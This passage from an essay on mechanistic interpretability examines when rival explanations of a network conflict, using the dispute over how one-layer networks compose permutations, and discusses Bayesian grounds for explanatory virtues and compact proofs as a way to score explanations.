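The claim of a common cause also seems too strong. The salmon result came from testing many brain regions without correcting for chance, which is a different mistake. The paper separately lists estimation error, poorly fitting explanations and claims that go beyond the measurements. Heap and colleagues' result for random networks probably belongs in the last category. Non-identifiability is a better diagnosis when several explanations pass the same causal tests.

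### When two accounts really conflict

Two explanations of the same model can both be true if they describe it at different levels of detail, as "Head 9.9 copies names" and "the circuit outputs the name that occurs once" do for GPT-2 small. Philosophers call this view explanatory pluralism, and Méloux and colleagues accept it. They count two explanations as incompatible only if both address the same behaviour with the same kind of simplification but propose different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the model.

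Even under this definition, explanations can look more opposed than they are. In the example with two copies, "neuron A carries the signal" and "neuron B carries the signal" are both true. They conflict only if each also includes the claim that no other neuron carries it, which authors often leave unstated.

The two accounts conflict more clearly if they predict different results for the same intervention. If no such intervention exists, they differ only in how they describe the network, and no experiment can distinguish them.

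Whether the choice of explanation matters also depends on what it is used for. Any of the 85 perfect circuits is enough to predict the XOR network's output. But someone who tried to remove a behaviour by deleting neuron A would fail if neuron B could produce it alone.

### A dispute over permutations

Interpretability researchers have had a dispute of this kind about a network with one hidden layer. The network combines permutations, which are rules for reordering a set of objects. Five cards have 120 permutations. The network receives two of them, a and b, and must output ab, the permutation equivalent to applying b and then a.

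Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can assign each permutation a matrix M so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. On this account, the network looks up M(a) and M(b), multiplies them in its hidden layer, and gives each possible answer c a score:

score(c) = trace of M(a) × M(b) × M(c)⁻¹

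The trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and it is highest when c = ab. The account predicts that the matrices will appear in the input weights, their product in the hidden layer and the traces in the output. Chughtai and colleagues reported finding all three. In their main network, the traces from just two kinds of matrix accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output scores, and removing the rest did not worsen its performance.

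Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. By their account, each neuron tests whether ab belongs to a particular set of permutations (a coset), such as all those that move a card from position 5 to position 1. Suppose b moves the card from position 5 to position k, and a moves the card in position m to position 1. The card that started in position 5 then reaches position 1 exactly when k equals m. The neuron receives a number for m from a and the negative of the number for k from b, so the two cancel when k equals m. The network then favours the answer that belongs to the same sets as ab.

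The two accounts predict nearly the same output. For the main kind of matrix, the trace equals the number of cards that c and ab send to the same position, minus one. If each set fixes the destination of one card, the number of sets that contain both c and ab is the same, but without the "minus one". Chughtai and colleagues' evidence about the output therefore could not distinguish between the accounts.

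Stander and colleagues looked for evidence that could distinguish between the explanations. They found no sign of the matrix product in the hidden layer, except for trivial matrices with a single entry. The hidden neurons normally output zero for any negative input, so a negative input gives the same output as a perfect cancellation. When Stander and colleagues used the absolute value instead, only a perfect cancellation gave zero. The network's performance improved slightly, which the matrix account gave no reason to expect.

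Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both teams had correctly described individual neurons but had not explained how they work together. Each neuron uses only one kind of matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues had said, and responds to cosets, as Stander and colleagues had said. Both had missed that the matrices shuffle a small set of points. The main kind moves five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space just as a permutation moves five cards. A complete circuit has 25 neurons, one for every ordered pair of points, which together favour the right answer.

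Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which they knew the coset account could not hold, and got results in the same direction. A reviewer who ran those interventions and got the results the coset account predicted would therefore have had little reason to believe the account, since a network that worked differently could pass the same tests.

Lan and colleagues use the dispute to argue for better auditing, and say the two studies can't be compared because their experimental methods differed. But Stander and colleagues had recreated the earlier setup, so the disagreement seems better explained by the structure that both teams overlooked. Later theory supports part of what the accounts have in common. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a simplified network trained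 on every pair of inputs, each neuron almost always settles on a single kind of matrix (along with its mirror image, where the two differ). The theorem covers a different activation function and doesn't establish Wu's account of how the neurons combine.

### What plausibility can add

When several explanations pass every available test, people tend to pick the most plausible. Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to provide better grounds for that choice, using the permutation dispute as their opening example. They list "explanatory virtues", properties they consider reliable signs of truth, including simplicity, unification and fit with accepted knowledge.

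Bayes' rule shows when such a preference is justified. For two explanations E₁ and E₂, evidence x and background knowledge B:

P(E₁ | x, B) / P(E₂ | x, B) = [P(x | E₁, B) / P(x | E₂, B)] × [P(E₁ | B) / P(E₂ | B)]

If both explanations predict the evidence equally well, the first ratio on the right is 1 and only the prior odds remain. Suppose E₁ is simple, E₂ is complicated, and the tests can't distinguish them. If training produces the simple mechanism in 80 of every 100 such networks, choosing the simple explanation will be right 80% of the time, but if it does so in only 20, that choice will be right only 20% of the time. A preference for simple explanations therefore helps only if trained networks tend to be simple in the same sense.

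Simplicity can also help through the first ratio. An explanation with adjustable parts that could have fitted any of ten results gives the observed result a probability of about 0.1. An explanation that predicted this result in advance gives it a probability near 1, so the ratio favors that explanation by a factor of about ten. This advantage comes from making a risky prediction, so it disappears if both explanations made the same one.

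Unification can work in a similar way. For two observations, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's measure is:

log [P(x₁ and x₂ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × P(x₂ | E))]

Suppose each of two heads has a 50% chance of copying names. If a shared cause makes both copy or neither, the chance that both copy is 50%. If the heads are independent, it is 25%. Finding that only one copies would therefore refute the shared-cause explanation. Finding that both copy would favour it by two to one, which is a reason to prefer the unifying explanation that doesn't depend on taste.

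Whether trained networks are simple depends on the measure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities in an explanation, the length of its description and the length of the shortest program that could generate it, and these can rank explanations differently. In the permutation networks, for example, two of the available kinds of matrix are both four by four, but networks learn one of them much more often. Wu and colleagues point out that a complete circuit for the common kind needs at least 25 neurons, while the other needs 100. A preference for circuits with few neurons would therefore have been a good guide here, unlike a preference for small matrices.

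In the example with neurons A and B, however, preferring fewer neurons would rule out the only circuit that holds up under every intervention. The remaining circuits, A by itself and B by itself, are interchangeable, so simplicity would give no reason to choose between them either.

It is harder to judge the value of checking whether an explanation fits accepted knowledge, because there is no record of how often accepted mechanistic claims hold up when retested.

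### Scoring an explanation by its proof

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduces a way to score an explanation without asking anyone how convincing it is. The method converts the explanation into a program that proves a minimum accuracy for the network. If the explanation is good, the proven minimum should be close to the network's true accuracy, and the program should need less computation than trying every input.

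Wu and colleagues applied the method to 100 networks trained on permutations of five cards. There are 14,400 possible pairs of inputs, so it is easy to check them all, but doing so requires no understanding of the network. Their program works in four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised version of the network.
2. Calculate the margin by which the idealised network prefers the right answer.
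3. Calculate a limit on how far the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than that limit.

Suppose the idealised network gives the right answer a 10-point lead. If the real scores can shift the comparison by at most 6 points, the real network must also be right. If they could shift it by 12, the real network might still be right, but the program can't guarantee it. A false explanation can only make the bound worse; it can't produce a false guarantee, because the third step compares the idealised network with the real weights.

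The symmetry in Wu's explanation makes the margin the same for every pair, so the program can find it by running the idealised network once. The whole calculation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every pair. The advantage should grow with the number of permutations, because the calculation's time increases with the square of that number, while the time for trying every pair increases with its cube.

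| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues' explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | Not reported |

The average falls in the middle because the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and nothing for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found that many of these networks did not fit their explanation, for example because they lacked neurons for some pairs of points. Yet all 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams described. A reviewer checking only for those properties would have passed every network, including those that Wu and colleagues did not understand.

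The coset account's score of zero is weaker evidence against it. Wu and colleagues wrote the program for this rival account themselves and made worst-case assumptions wherever the account left something open. They acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been too harsh and that turning an explanation into a program is an informal step. So the method still needs someone's judgement, though not to assess the final result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs highly on their list of virtues, but Jaburi and Gross both co-wrote the permutation study.

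A good proof also doesn't rule out other explanations. Two incompatible accounts could in principle each yield a short proof with a tight bound, since the proof guarantees only the network's accuracy.

The larger obstacle is scale. Gross and colleagues tested the method on one-layer transformers without MLPs, whose task was to find the largest number in a short list. They found that small errors without any pattern add up and weaken the bound. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe extending the method to much larger models as an open problem. A proof based on the name-mover circuit would have to put an upper bound on the combined effect of everything the explanation leaves out across all 12 layers of GPT-2 small. If that upper bound exceeded the model's margin in favour of "Mary", the proof could not guarantee that the model prefers "Mary", even if head 9.9 does copy names.
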